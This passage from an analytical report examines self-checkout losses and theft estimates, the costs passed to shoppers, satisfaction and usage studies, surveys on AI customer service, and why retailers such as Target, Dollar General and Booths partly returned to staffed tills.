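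Press accounts of the 2026 study disagree about the trend. The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have risen since 2018 as a share of store sales, while Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher than in 2018. Both can be right, because they refer to different things. Dremin, who writes a business newsletter, sets out the study's estimates for the two dates:

| Self-checkout losses | 2018 | 2024 |
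|---|---|---|
| As a share of sales at the machines | 0.44% | 0.46% |
| As a share of all store sales | 0.12% | 0.28% |
| As a share of all store losses | Under 10% | 28.5% |

Self-checkouts lose about as much per €100 of sales put through them as they did in 2018. But shoppers now use them for much more of their shopping, so these losses have more than doubled as a share of store sales. Dividing the second row by the third gives total store losses of about 1% of sales in 2024 and at least 1.2% in 2018, which agrees with Convenience Store. In Beck's survey, which falls between the two dates, 93 retailers estimated on average that self-checkout caused 23% of unexplained store losses, which fits the same trend.

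The figures in the table don't quite agree. If 41% of sales go through self-checkout and 0.46% of that is lost, the loss is 0.19% of store sales, not 0.28%, so the estimates probably come from different groups of retailers. The direction is still clear, since the 2018 figure would have to be badly wrong to reverse it.

Dremin's further claim that each transaction moved to the machines is now much riskier than in 2018 looks like a mistake. Dremin and Everseen both say that losses rise by 0.030–0.048% for each extra 1% of transactions. If those are percentage points of store sales, a store with half its transactions at the machines would lose an extra 1.5–2.4% of sales, but the study's measured rise was 0.26 points. A tenth of the stated rate would fit, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point.

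Figures from companies that sell checkout technology need more caution. Grabango, which sells a checkout-free system, put self-checkout losses at 3.5% of sales, more than 16 times the rate for cashiers, according to Kiosk Marketplace (2023). That rate can't be typical, because with 41% of sales going through the machines, it would cost a store 1.4% of its total sales. In the 2026 study, British stores with self-checkout lost 1.96% in total, only 0.61 percentage points more than the 1.35% lost by stores without it.

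According to Retail Optimiser, Trigo, which sells systems that track shoppers in the aisles, says that shoppers hide 80% of commonly stolen items before they reach the checkout. Each seller places most of the loss where its own product works. Everseen reports the 2026 study more accurately, but it calls the gap between shrink rates of 1.96% and 1.35% a 31% difference, when shrink is 45% higher in the stores with machines.

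Companies have also helped fund the independent research. The checkout maker NCR gave an extra grant for the 2018 study, according to *Self-Checkout in Retail*, and Everseen did the same for Beck's survey. NCR would presumably have preferred the study to find small losses, so the large losses it found count in the study's favour.

### Mistakes, theft and the honest suspect

The 2018 study also shows how often ordinary shoppers get the bill wrong. Its data came from Scan and Go, a system in which shoppers scan goods with a handheld device as they pick them up. Staff had rechecked a few items in each of 17 million baskets and found an error in 2.88% of the baskets. One company had rechecked every item in 20,000 randomly chosen baskets and found an error in 43.4% of them.

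Partial checks miss most errors because most items in a basket are correct. If one item in a basket of 50 is unscanned and an employee rescans five at random, she has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. The full checks all come from one company, whose customers may be unusually careless, but that would hardly explain a fifteenfold gap.

The error rate per item is low. The study estimated that a shopper with 50 items has a 60% chance of making at least one mistake. If every item carries the same risk p, then

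1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.6

which gives p ≈ 1.8%. Someone who scans more than 98% of items correctly will therefore still get most large shops wrong. The same p gives an 84% chance of a mistake with 100 items, close to the study's own figure of almost nine in ten. These errors include theft, and they come from handheld scanners, so the rate at fixed machines may be quite different.

Nobody knows how much of the loss is theft. The retailers in the 2026 study gave estimates from 6% to 80%. Beck's respondents put the malicious share at 48% on average, and in a survey of self-checkout supervisors the average was 51%, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *ECR Retail Loss report offers insights into realities of managing self-checkout* (2022). The two averages are close, but both reflect opinions, since a machine can record that an item went unscanned without recording why.

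Two surveys of shoppers don't settle the question either, because neither shows how much money thieves took. In a LendingTree survey of 2,000 consumers, reported by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 15% of self-checkout users admitted to stealing on purpose, and others presumably stole without admitting it. The Grocer found that almost 40% of British shoppers had failed to scan at least one item, but that figure includes accidents as well as theft.

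Some accounts treat the losses as theft despite the uncertainty. The Grocer describes the 22% rise as theft, although the university calls it a rise in losses. Babson Thought & Action, a business school's magazine, says retailers report 33–60% more "stolen goods". Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss instead attributes most of the loss to ordinary people making everyday mistakes. He considers this good news because shops can prevent mistakes through design. His view is plausible given the error rates above, but the range of 6–80% doesn't establish it.

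The dispute matters because stores should treat a thief differently from a shopper who has made a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people use a store's machines in a day, and 30 of them leave an item unscanned. A camera catches 28 of them and wrongly flags 20 other people, so staff have 48 people to deal with. If theft explains 6% of the missed scans, about two of the 48 are thieves. If it explains 80%, about 22 are. Even at the highest estimate, more than half of the people flagged have stolen nothing. The false-alarm rate is invented, and the example applies the retailers' estimated shares of losses to people. But thieves probably take more expensive items than careless shoppers forget to scan, which would make the true number of thieves smaller.

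Badly designed machines bring more honest customers under suspicion. Gamman, Ekblom and Doruff (2020), in *Self-Checkout*, studied the checkouts of four retailers and found machines "plonked" wherever they would fit and shoppers who were not always sure how to use them. The 2018 study attributes errors to barcodes that are hard to scan, products with more than one barcode, and goods that the shop had entered wrongly in its system. ECR Retail Loss says that weight checks can stop shoppers who have done nothing wrong if the shop does not keep its list of product weights up to date.

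Thin staffing makes the problem worse. In the supervisors' survey, 59% usually worked alone, and the largest group, 38%, looked after seven or more machines, although 84% of them thought six should be the maximum. According to Everseen, the 2026 study found 1,000 extra calls for help for every 10,000 extra transactions at the machines. At that rate, a supervisor with seven machines has little time to work out whether someone is confused or stealing.

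### How the loss reaches other customers

The evidence is much better on what shops lose than on what they pass on.

| Cost to customers | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Higher prices | Inferred from shrink, not measured |
| Paying twice for an item | Measured, but only for handheld scanners |
| Stops for help or a false alert | Calls for help measured; false alerts only reported |
| Gates, cameras and receipt checks | Effect on shrink measured; delay and discomfort only reported |
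| False accusations | Only reported |
| Gaps on shelves from wrong stock records | Only reported |

A household that spends €100 a week on groceries would pay at most about €13.50 more a year if shops passed on the whole first-year rise in shrink of 0.26 percentage points. All customers would pay the increase, including those who use a staffed till and those who scan carefully.

Savings on wages, however, push prices down. On a €20 basket, a loss of 0.46% comes to about 9 cents, or about 22 seconds of a cashier's time at €15 an hour. A self-checkout still saves the shop money if it cuts staff time per basket by more than this, plus enough to cover the cost of the machine, and competition may pass some of the gain on to shoppers. Shrink studies measure stock, not shelf prices, so they cannot show whether ΔP in the customer's formula is positive or negative. The pump studies in the Netherlands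 and Oregon showed this for fuel, and a similar study is needed for groceries.

According to Everseen, executives at Kroger, Target, Dollar General and TJX told investors in early 2026 that falling shrink was raising margins and profits. This suggests that the companies did not pass the whole gain on to customers in lower prices, though they may cut prices later if their rivals do. The fall in shrink also had several causes. O'Bannon (2026), in *Retail Theft Evolves as Shoplifting Declines but Fraud Schemes Evolve*, reports that American shoplifting incidents fell by 12.4% in 2025, which need not be connected with self-checkout.

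Cindy Whittington, a shopper in Virginia, told Fortune (2023) that she was paying more and working harder and should get a 5% discount. Everseen puts grocers' net margins at 2–4%, so a 5% discount would wipe out the profit on her shopping. A discount of a few cents a basket would be easier to justify, because that is about what a grocer saves when a machine saves half a minute of a cashier's time.

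Shoppers sometimes scan an item twice by mistake and pay too much. ECR Retail Loss says these double scans bring retailers significant profit but also make their stock records inaccurate. In the 2018 study, partial checks of Scan and Go baskets found errors worth 0.52% of sales, and accounting for double scans reduced the net loss to 0.31%. As a rough estimate, customers therefore overpaid by up to 0.21% of sales, or about 0.1% if the 0.52% already counted errors in both directions.

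On a €50 shop, this is 5 to 10 cents on average, about the same as the upper limit of the price effect. The true figure may well be higher, since partial checks miss most errors. A shopper who pays twice for a joint of beef loses far more than the average. She finds the error only if she reads her receipt, and she has to queue at the service desk to get her money back.

No shrink study counts false accusations, because a shopper stopped by mistake has taken no stock. ECR Retail Loss describes the rechecking of Scan and Go baskets as a tense moment, which customers often take as a sign that the shop distrusts them. It advises staff to let shoppers who have made errors save face. This advice suggests that retailers know about the problem, but it doesn't show how often staff wrongly accuse shoppers or whom they tend to accuse.

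### Which fixes work, and what they ask of shoppers

On-screen prompts burden shoppers the least. When a camera or scale detects a possible missed scan, the screen asks the shopper to check or rescan the item. According to the University of Leicester, customers correct the error themselves in more than 80% of cases. Nobody has to decide whether the shopper was careless or dishonest, and a shopper who was trying to avoid paying can have a change of mind. Hopkins told The Grocer that the biggest gains come from making accuracy easier, not from trying to judge customers' intent.

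The 80% figure covers only the errors the system notices. The university also reports that technology for identifying missed scans cut losses by just 9%. The two figures may come from different retailers, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that much of the loss never triggers a prompt. The same cameras could in principle warn a shopper who has scanned an item twice. Few shops would install them mainly to save customers money, though better stock records might justify some of the cost.

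Weight checks compare the goods in the bagging area with the items scanned. Retailers in Beck's survey used them more than any other control at fixed machines and rated them the most effective. Yet the 2018 study found that some retailers had switched them off because they annoyed customers so much. A video system that displays a polite question is less unpleasant for customers than a scale that locks the machine until an employee comes, even if it catches slightly less.

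Showing shoppers live video of themselves at self-checkout reduced losses by 12%. The video adds no time to checkout, but some people will dislike seeing their own face on a security screen.

Exit gates open when the shopper has paid, often after she scans her receipt. At one retailer, they reduced walkaways by 28% and cut total store losses by 0.3–0.4% of sales over a year. That is more than the average first-year rise in shrink, so its stores probably had an unusually serious problem and other shops would save less. If a gate delays each shopper by five seconds and her time is worth €15 an hour, she loses 2 cents, while the shop saves 6 to 8 cents on a €20 basket. The total cost falls, but the shopper is worse off unless lower prices save her at least 2 cents. Gates also subject everyone to a check for non-payment, and they can trap a person who has bought nothing or lost the receipt.

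Retailers have cheaper ways to deal with shoppers who leave without paying by mistake. Those in the walkaway survey had made the payment screen clearer, added louder tones and told shoppers plainly when they had not yet paid. Some had trained attendants to ask "Would you like a receipt?" as a reminder. All of these measures help a shopper whose card has failed, since she would rather find out at the machine than at the door.

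Receipt and basket checks are harder to defend. A partial check delays the shopper and usually misses any error. A full check finds the error, but an employee has to rescan the whole basket, which uses up most of the time the shopper saved by scanning it herself. Beck's respondents rated algorithm-targeted checks the most effective control for Scan and Go. Targeting spares most customers, but those it picks will be stopped repeatedly, and some of them will be innocent.

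More help from staff benefits both shops and customers. According to Everseen, the 2026 study found that better training for supervisors lowered shrink by 23 basis points and sped up responses to alerts by 30%. Shoppers who need help get it sooner, and those tempted to steal see someone nearby. But training costs money, and having each supervisor watch fewer machines takes more staff, so the shop loses part of the saving that led it to install the machines. Some retailers have taken machines out, including Dollar General, which converted or removed them in about 12,000 stores, according to Fortune (2025).

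Some retailers in the 2026 study expect more shoppers to adapt by switching barcodes, stacking products to hide one from the camera, or making a payment fail on purpose. Prompts do little to stop someone who has planned the theft. If this kind of loss grows, shops will rely more on gates and checks, and honest customers will spend more time proving that they have paid.

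## What customer satisfaction and usage figures show

Shoppers keep using self-checkout despite the errors, alerts and gates. According to Neerman, the machines take 41% of sales in the stores that have them. Figures like this, and high satisfaction scores, don't prove that customers are better off. A shopper may use a machine she dislikes because the only open till has a long queue. She may also be satisfied with a service that takes more of her time than the old one did, if she never compares the two.

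### What people like and dislike about self-service

*Self-Service Technologies* (Meuter, Ostrom and colleagues, 2000) sorted 823 customer stories about cash machines, card-reading petrol pumps, automated phone lines, online shops and similar services. Of these, 459 described especially good experiences and 364 described especially bad ones. The stories came from members of an online survey panel, who could win one of ten $50 prizes.

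| Why the experience was good | Share | Why the experience was bad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved time | 30% | The technology failed | 43% |
| Simply did its job | 21% | Poor design of the service, such as fees or limits | 19% |
| Easy to use | 16% | Poor design of the technology, such as unclear menus | 17% |
| Solved an urgent problem | 11% | Something went wrong afterwards | 17% |
| Available at any time | 8% | The customer's own mistake | 4% |
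| Saved money | 6% | | |
| Available anywhere | 5% | | |
| No need to deal with staff | 3% | | |

The biggest benefit people reported was saving time, and few mentioned money. Most bad experiences were caused by things the company controls, though people are also slow to blame themselves. About a third of those who described a good experience credited both themselves and the machine, while only one in nine of those who described a bad one accepted part of the blame.

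Failures that emerge after the transaction matter most for anyone who relies on satisfaction scores. The customer finishes her order or payment, believes that all is well, and later finds out that the goods never came or the bank entered the wrong account number. If the company had asked her for a rating as she finished, she would probably have given a good one. Customers were also most likely to complain about these failures. About 68% of those affected complained to the company, compared with 30% of those who found the technology badly designed. Of the complainers who described how they did it, 83% phoned or went in person, so the failures took up staff time too.

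People were more willing to use a service again and recommend it after a technical failure than after a service design problem, averaging 4.62 and 3.66 respectively on a seven-point scale. That makes sense, since a bad rule will still be in place next week, when a broken cash machine will probably be working again.

These percentages describe stories people remembered, so they don't show how often self-service fails. The panel was also younger, richer and better educated than the American population. Meuter and colleagues wanted people with plenty of experience of self-service, and they warned against generalising from the numbers. They expected some of the satisfaction to fade. The 21% who were happy that the machine did its job were partly enjoying a novelty, and few people today are delighted when a cash machine works.

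### When there is no alternative

A customer who disliked cash machines in 2000 could usually go to a teller. Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach (2011), in *De invloed van gedwongen gebruik van technology-based self-service*, tested forced use, where customers don't have that choice. They approached 4,000 customers of the Dutch railway company NS, which cooperated in the study, and received 1,150 usable responses. Each person imagined either buying a ticket or looking up travel information. The scenarios were randomly assigned and offered one self-service option (a machine or the internet), a choice of two options, or a free choice between machine, internet and staffed counter. In some of the single-option scenarios, customers could still ask an employee for help.

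The table shows average ratings on what the paper describes as seven-point scales.

| Choice in the scenario | Railway (tickets) | Using self-service (tickets) | Railway (information) | Using self-service (information) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-service option, no employee | 2.66 | 2.48 | 3.15 | 2.59 |
| One self-service option, employee as a fall-back | 3.73 | 2.89 | 4.02 | 3.01 |
| Two options | 4.36 | 3.55 | 4.79 | 3.58 |
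| Machine, internet or counter | 5.04 | 3.78 | 5.09 | 3.65 |

Being forced to use a ticket machine lowered customers' ratings of the railway more than their ratings of the machine. Ticket buyers who had no choice and no one to turn to for help rated the railway 2.4 points lower than those with a full choice. That is a very large difference, since ratings within each group typically vary by about one point.

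Having an employee to fall back on closed about 45% of that gap, both for tickets and for information. *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service* (Dabholkar, 2008), an English summary of the research, describes the fall-back as offsetting the harm, but on these figures it offset less than half.

More surprisingly, Reinders and colleagues found that offering a choice between two kinds of self-service helped as much as offering a choice between self-service and a staffed counter. Passengers apparently objected more to having no choice than to the absence of staff. A railway could therefore raise its ratings by adding a website to its ticket machines, but this wouldn't help passengers who can't use either.

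Participants only imagined this situation. The scenario stated outright that they had no choice, but a traveller rushing for a train may barely notice the lack of choice if the machine works. No one measured how long a ticket took to buy or whether it was the right one. Cserdi and Kenesei (2020) point out in *Attitudes to forced adoption of new technologies in public transportation services* that passengers often face a new system just as the old one disappears. Some of the annoyance may then come from having to learn something new, and that part should pass.

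### Satisfied customers and stuck ones

Dutch ticket buyers with no choice also said they were more likely to switch to another means of transport, scoring 3.99 against 2.52 for those with a full choice. But people's predictions about their own loyalty are unreliable. *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?* (Buell, Campbell and Frei, 2009) used records of what customers actually did.

Researchers counted the transactions that each of 26,924 customers of a large American bank made in 2003 with tellers, phone staff, phone menus, cash machines, online banking and online bill payment. By the end of 2004, about 6% of them had closed all their accounts. The bank had also phoned these customers within a day of a branch visit to ask how satisfied they were overall, and the average answer was 4.15 on a scale of 1 to 5.

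Satisfaction was almost the same whether customers used self-service for everything or for nothing. The estimated difference was 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. But customers who used only online banking and bill payment were about 3.3 percentage points more likely to keep an account than similar customers who used neither, and adjusting for satisfaction left that figure almost unchanged. Heavy users of cash machines and phone menus were no more likely to stay than anyone else.

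Buell and colleagues attribute the pattern to switching costs, the time and trouble of moving to another company. A customer who has entered the details of every firm she pays would have to enter them again at a new bank, whereas cash machines work much the same everywhere.

"Stuck" may be a little strong, however. The researchers inferred how hard it was to leave from the loyalty that satisfaction could not explain; they did not measure it. People who set up online payments may be those who already plan to stay, and with an average score of 4.15, most of these customers were reasonably happy. Still, the study shows that a bank can't take its online customers' loyalty as a sign that they prefer the service.

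Customers who are stuck with a company can still be satisfied. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), a press release about a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, reports that 92% of people who stayed with a company for its good service were satisfied, compared with 71% of those who found it too difficult to switch and 64% of those who had no other option.

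### Loyalty after the checkout

People can switch grocery shops more easily than banks, so resentment of self-checkout should show up as lost business. *Entitled to Be Served* (Nusrat and Huang, 2021) reports four studies comparing staffed and self-service tills, and a later version, *Feeling rewarded and entitled to be served* (Nusrat and Huang, 2024), reports five.

In one of the earlier studies, 279 online participants described their last grocery trip. Those who had used a cashier felt more valued by the store than those who had used self-checkout (5.79 against 5.37). But shoppers choose their own checkout, and those who pick the machine may already be in a worse mood or a greater hurry. The next three studies avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to imagine one kind of checkout. Among 180 students imagining a purchase of 15 items, willingness to return to the store averaged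 5.13 with a cashier and 4.33 without. Among 240 online participants during the pandemic, the averages were closer, at 6.01 with a cashier and 5.73 without.

The last of the four studies had 423 participants and varied the number of items. With 18 items, willingness to return was 5.92 after a cashier and 5.68 after self-checkout, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The self-checkout group with 18 items still said they would very probably come back. With six items there was no significant difference. So self-checkout lowers willingness to return only slightly, at least among online participants, and the effect depends on having a lot to scan.

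Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* describes two scenarios, one in which a cashier scanned and bagged the goods and one in which the shopper did both. It mentions no queue. If there is no wait for a cashier, self-service loses its main advantage, since saving time was the most common source of satisfaction in the 2000 study. The comparison is fair for quiet periods but probably too harsh on self-checkout when the store is busy.

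Participants in the fifth study read a short passage before a real shopping trip, either about trees or about how completing a demanding task yourself can feel rewarding. Among those who read about effort, self-checkout users were as loyal to the store as people who used a cashier. The researchers suggest that stores encourage customers to see effort this way. The passage didn't reduce anyone's work, so a store that took this advice could raise its loyalty scores while its customers did as much work as before.

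Paying shoppers for the work would lower their costs. Coupons in the News' *The final word on whether self checkouts are terrific or terrible* (2024) reports that the researchers also propose discounts or free products. It says Rhode Island legislator Megan Cotter introduced a bill requiring a 10% discount on self-checkout purchases of ten or more items. The bill died in committee after retailers opposed it. A 10% discount is well above grocers' margins, but a threshold based on basket size fits the evidence on which shoppers mind the work.

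### What heavy use of self-checkout proves

Usage figures avoid the problems of imagined scenarios because they record real choices. But the choice depends on what else is open. Take an invented store with 100 shoppers an hour:

- 30 prefer the machines even when the staffed queue is just as quick;
- 30 more would use a machine to save two minutes;
- 25 more would do so to save five minutes;
- 15 would wait for a cashier however long it took.

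Suppose self-checkout machines handle 30% of a store's shoppers when there are plenty of cashiers. If the manager closes a till and the staffed queue becomes two minutes slower than the machines, their share rises to 60%, and at five minutes slower it reaches 85%, even though shoppers' preferences haven't changed. A usage share measures preference only when a staffed lane is open and equally quick, so a store that cuts cashiers and then counts machine users is partly measuring its own staffing.

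Self-checkouts make up about 38% of lanes in American grocery chains, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Self-checkout can be convenient, but human cashiers may inspire more customer loyalty* (2024). This figure is of limited use for judging how much shoppers use them. Shops rarely staff all the other lanes at once, so self-checkouts' share of open lanes is probably higher.

Fees distort usage figures in the same way. Buell and colleagues list several companies that charged for human help in the early 2000s. Bank One charged $1 to $3 for a support call, and Hewlett-Packard charged $25 to $30 for phone support while its online help was free. If customers then moved online, that showed they wanted to avoid the fee.

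Some people prefer to serve themselves. Meuter and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Bateson, which found that a significant group still chose self-service when the usual savings in time and money were removed. Nobody seems to have repeated that test in a modern supermarket. NCR Voyix, which makes self-checkout machines and so has an interest in showing that they are popular, found in a survey that 43% of consumers preferred them to a traditional checkout, according to Coupons in the News.

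Self-checkout machines handle 41% of sales, so many shoppers must be able to use them and find them good enough under the conditions their stores offer.

### What surveys on AI customer service found

Companies in the customer service business paid for most of the recent surveys about AI, and their results look contradictory at first. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises service managers, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports further results from the same survey. EMARKETER's *AI customer service resolves issues but fails to build brand loyalty* summarises a 2026 survey by Gladly, a customer service software company. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) covers a poll by Parloa, which sells AI service agents.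 Qualtrics, the fourth company, sells software for measuring customer experience.

| Survey | Who answered | Good news for AI service | Bad news for AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 3,566 consumers and business customers | 50% find contact easier when companies use generative AI | 87% call access to a person essential; 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience |
| Gladly | US adults who use AI support (number not given) | 88% say it resolved their issue; 59% prefer to start with AI | 22% say it made them prefer the company |
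| Qualtrics | Over 20,000 consumers in 14 countries | More than four in five users saw some benefit | Nearly one in five saw none |
| Parloa | 1,001 US adults | 85% would probably accept a system that solves nine problems in ten | 13.6% trust AI with complex requests |

Some sponsors benefit from unflattering results. A company that sells better chatbots gains when managers worry about bad ones, and Parloa's marketing chief used the poll to warn that customers are "fed up". It is therefore safer to assess each question separately than to discount every number by the same amount.

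In Gartner's survey, 87% agreed that companies using generative AI must offer a way to reach a person, but agreeing required no trade-off. Customers might answer differently if asked to choose between a ten-minute wait for a person and an instant answer from an AI agent. The finding that 50% find contact easier is also incomplete, because the rest may have noticed no difference or found it harder.

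Gladly's figures are less contradictory than they look. Removing a wrong charge only puts a customer back where she started, so it gives her little reason to like the company more. The 22% would be a poor result if human staff did better, but EMARKETER gives no comparable figure for them. It also doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions, so small differences between Gladly's figures and anyone else's mean little.

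Qualtrics reports that AI customer service has a failure rate almost four times that of AI use in general. Its figures imply that around 5% of general users saw no benefit. Part of the gap may reflect a lack of choice, since a customer disputing a bill uses whatever tool the company provides, while someone asking an AI for a recipe has chosen the tool and can stop using it at any time. Another part may arise because a disputed bill is a harder problem.

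The most encouraging number comes from the Parloa poll, in which 85% of people said they would be likely to embrace a system that solves their issue nine times out of ten. Tangermann treats such a system as a distant prospect, but 88% of Gladly's respondents said that AI had resolved their issue. That figure counts users who reported a success, not problems solved, and a person who has had one success and three failures might still say yes. Even so, the gap between what customers say they would accept and what AI agents deliver on simple problems may be fairly small.

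Gartner also found that 49% of customers said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact. Gartner analyst Eric Keller attributes this gap to earlier bad experiences. Those are probably part of the reason, but the wording also suggests that many companies simply had no chatbot to offer.

The same customers were about three times as likely to take their problem to an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini as to the company's own chatbot. They chose these tools freely, so this is better evidence of a preference for AI help than any of the opinion questions. But outside tools usually can't issue refunds, so many of these customers still had to contact the company.

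The surveys agree most on customers' need to be able to reach a person. Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, and the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. In Gladly's survey, 45% liked AI service only if a person was easy to reach, and 57% expected a clear route to one within five exchanges. If a company blocked that route, 40% would give up or take their business elsewhere. The Dutch experiment, which assigned conditions at random, also found that having an employee as a fall-back raised the railway's rating by about a point.

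### Why the scores can mislead

Customers who answer a satisfaction survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose an AI agent solves the problems of 80 out of 100 customers. If 30% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the others answer the survey, 24 of the 26 responses are positive, which suggests a success rate of 92%. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the others answer, the same service appears to succeed 67% of the time.

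Qualtrics found that 30% of consumers tell nobody about a bad experience, nine points more than in 2021, and only 29% tell the company. If unhappy customers also skip company surveys, that would push scores up. The bank study missed customers who did everything online, because the bank phoned only people who had just visited a branch.

Satisfaction scores also depend on when companies survey customers. A survey sent right after a conversation can measure politeness and speed, but not whether a promised refund arrived. A customer who has just heard that her $40 refund is on its way will tend to rate the conversation highly, and that rating stays in the company's records even if the charge is still on next month's bill.

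Customers also judge time poorly. Four minutes spent scanning may feel shorter than four minutes in a queue because the shopper is busy. People in the 2000 study said that self-service saved time, but nobody had timed them. Weijters, Rangarajan and colleagues (2007) combined a survey with observation in a shop, including the time customers actually spent there. Few studies do this, and more should. A minute that feels shorter is less of a burden, so customers' impressions should affect v, the value of a minute, but not T, the number of minutes.

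Low expectations can also raise satisfaction scores. Someone who dreads phone menus may be delighted with an AI agent that merely understands her. Meuter and colleagues noted that satisfaction with machines may partly reflect how bad the staffed service had become. The comparison is fair if the staffed service was that poor, but it is misleading if a company let its phone queues grow and then presents customers' preference for the chatbot as a success.

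### Which customers the averages hide

Purchase size makes the clearest difference, as the comparison of 6 and 18 items showed. A shopper with a full trolley does more work and, judging by the error rates in the previous section, is more likely to make a mistake that brings an employee over. A single satisfaction score for self-checkout combines that shopper's experience with that of someone buying a sandwich.

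Age has a less consistent effect. Older customers of the American bank banked online less and were slightly more satisfied with the bank overall. Meuter and colleagues cite research from 1981 that found people willing to serve themselves tended to be younger, single and better educated, with lower incomes. The 1981 findings are old, and a 60-year-old today has probably used cash machines for most of her adult life. Experience may be a more useful measure than age. In the Dutch study, people with more experience of self-service rated it about 0.2 points higher, but they did not think any better of the railway for imposing it.

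Business customers seem to make more use of AI. According to Gartner, 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them, and the figure is 74% among business customers. An employee who reorders supplies every week has more practice, and more to gain from automating the task, than someone who contacts her phone company once a year.

The published results of these surveys and experiments give no separate figures for disabled customers or people using a second language. This is a serious gap, because forced use can leave these people with no service at all. If 95% of customers rate a machine 4.4 out of 5 and the other 5% can't use it and rate it 1, the average is 4.2, which would look fine to a manager. In practice the average would be even higher, because people who can't use the machine often leave before anyone asks for their opinion.

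Automation could also help some of these customers. An AI agent can work in many languages and never gets impatient, and a deaf customer may well prefer a typed chat to a phone call. But a voice agent that mishears an accent would make service worse. In Parloa's poll, 25.9% of Americans chose "talking to a bot that doesn't understand me" as their top complaint, more than chose any other, while 22.8% chose long hold times.

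## Why retailers and service companies partly went back to staff

Since 2023, several large companies have brought back staff to do work they had given to machines and customers. Companies reverse course because of their own costs and sales, which may have little to do with how long customers waited. A reversal is therefore not necessarily better evidence of bad service than a survey score, even though it costs money and embarrasses whoever approved the machines.

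### What the shops changed

Most of the retailers kept their self-checkouts and changed the item limits, the staffing or the permitted users.

| Retailer | What changed | Reason it gave | Other likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Ten-item limit in most stores from March 2024, with more staffed lanes | Speed and customer feedback | Theft |
| Dollar General | Machines converted or removed in about 12,000 stores in 2024 | More contact with customers, and shrink | Too few staff to watch the machines |
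| Booths | Machines removed from almost all its shops, announced November 2023 | Customer feedback | Competing on service, not price |
| Walmart | Machines removed from a few stores; some elsewhere reserved for members and delivery drivers at certain times | Faster access for those users | Theft, for the removals |
| Costco | More staff at the machines from 2023 | Non-members using other people's cards | |
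| Five Below | Staff to assist with most purchases from 2024 | Shrink | |

Target first tried item limits at some of its self-checkout lanes to cut waiting times and learn what customers preferred, according to MPR News' *Target is trying out item limits at some of its self-checkout lanes* (2023). Chain Store Age's *Target setting item limit for self-checkout* reports that self-checkout was twice as fast in the roughly 200 trial stores. Surveyed customers liked having a machine for a quick trip and a staffed lane for a big one.

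The speed result does not show that shoppers saved time overall. Someone with eight items finishes sooner than someone with forty, so an item limit speeds up the machines even if nobody leaves the shop earlier. A fair test would time every shopper. If 60 shoppers in 100 have small baskets and save two minutes each, they save 120 minutes in total, but the other 40 lose more than that if each waits over three minutes longer. Progressive Grocer reports that Target opened more staffed lanes, which should have protected shoppers with full trolleys, but the reported results do not include their times.

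Axios' *Target making a big change to self-checkout* (2024), which first reported the national limit, pointed out that the machines enable theft, which Target left out of its stated reasons. An item limit serves those reasons and also reduces theft, so the policy alone is not evidence of which mattered more. At the error rate in the 2018 shrink study, a shopper with ten items has a 17% chance of making a mistake, and one with 50 items has a 60% chance. With a limit, fewer self-checkout baskets need an employee's help, and cashiers handle the large ones.

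The published figures for Dollar General differ because they cover different stages of its withdrawal from self-checkout. According to Supermarket News, 14,000 of its stores had self-checkout in March 2024. The company had added "assisted checkout" in about 9,000 of them and planned to remove the machines from about 300 with the highest shrink. *Dollar General's self-checkout exit is bigger than expected* (Wilson, 2024) reports that it removed them from 3,000 more stores in May. The figure of 12,000 combines the 9,000 and the 3,000, and it probably overstates the removals, since Grocery Dive describes the first 9,000 conversions as covering "some or all" of a store's machines.

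Dollar General's chief executive, Todd Vasos, told investors that cutting back self-checkout was what customers wanted and could also have a material effect on shrink, as Fortune (2024) reports. ABC 17 News' *Dollar General is rolling back self-checkout in thousands of stores* reports 37 mentions of shrink on that call. The company used AI to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases and find the stores with the most theft and scanning errors. It planned to keep machines mostly in busy stores with low shrink, according to Chain Store Age's *Dollar General to offer self-checkout in 'limited' number of stores*. This choice of stores also suggests that shrink mattered more than customers' wishes, because a company that mainly wanted more contact with customers would have had no reason to choose its stores by shrink.

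Retailers' losses were large enough to explain their partial return to staff. Fortune reports that Dollar General's gross profit fell from 30.9% to 29.5% of sales in a year, partly because of shrink (stock lost to theft, damage or error). Analysts told ABC 17 News that the chain's thin staffing left it more exposed to theft than many rivals. Removing self-checkouts may have made some shoppers wait longer, because the cashier in a thinly staffed store may also be stocking the shelves.

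Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, is the clearest case of a retailer citing service as its reason for going back to staff. It said staff gave customers a better experience (Mollman, 2023), and ESM Magazine's *UK Supermarket Booths To Scrap Most Self-Service Tills* describes it as the first British grocer of significant size to reverse course. Its sales and profits had fallen in the year to March 2023, though its managing director blamed much of the fall in profit on an extra week in the accounts. He told The Grocer, "If the competition are driving prices down, we will drive quality." An upmarket grocer can charge for service in a way that a discounter can't, so Booths' decision is weak evidence of what most shoppers would pay for.

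Larger British rivals added self-checkouts instead. Retail Gazette's *Rage against the machine* reports that the number in supermarkets rose from 53,000 to 80,000 in five years, and that M&S added 800 in a year to cut costs. *Unexpected item in bagging area*, by the consumer group Which?, reports that 22% of shoppers in its 2023 survey said there were too few staffed tills.

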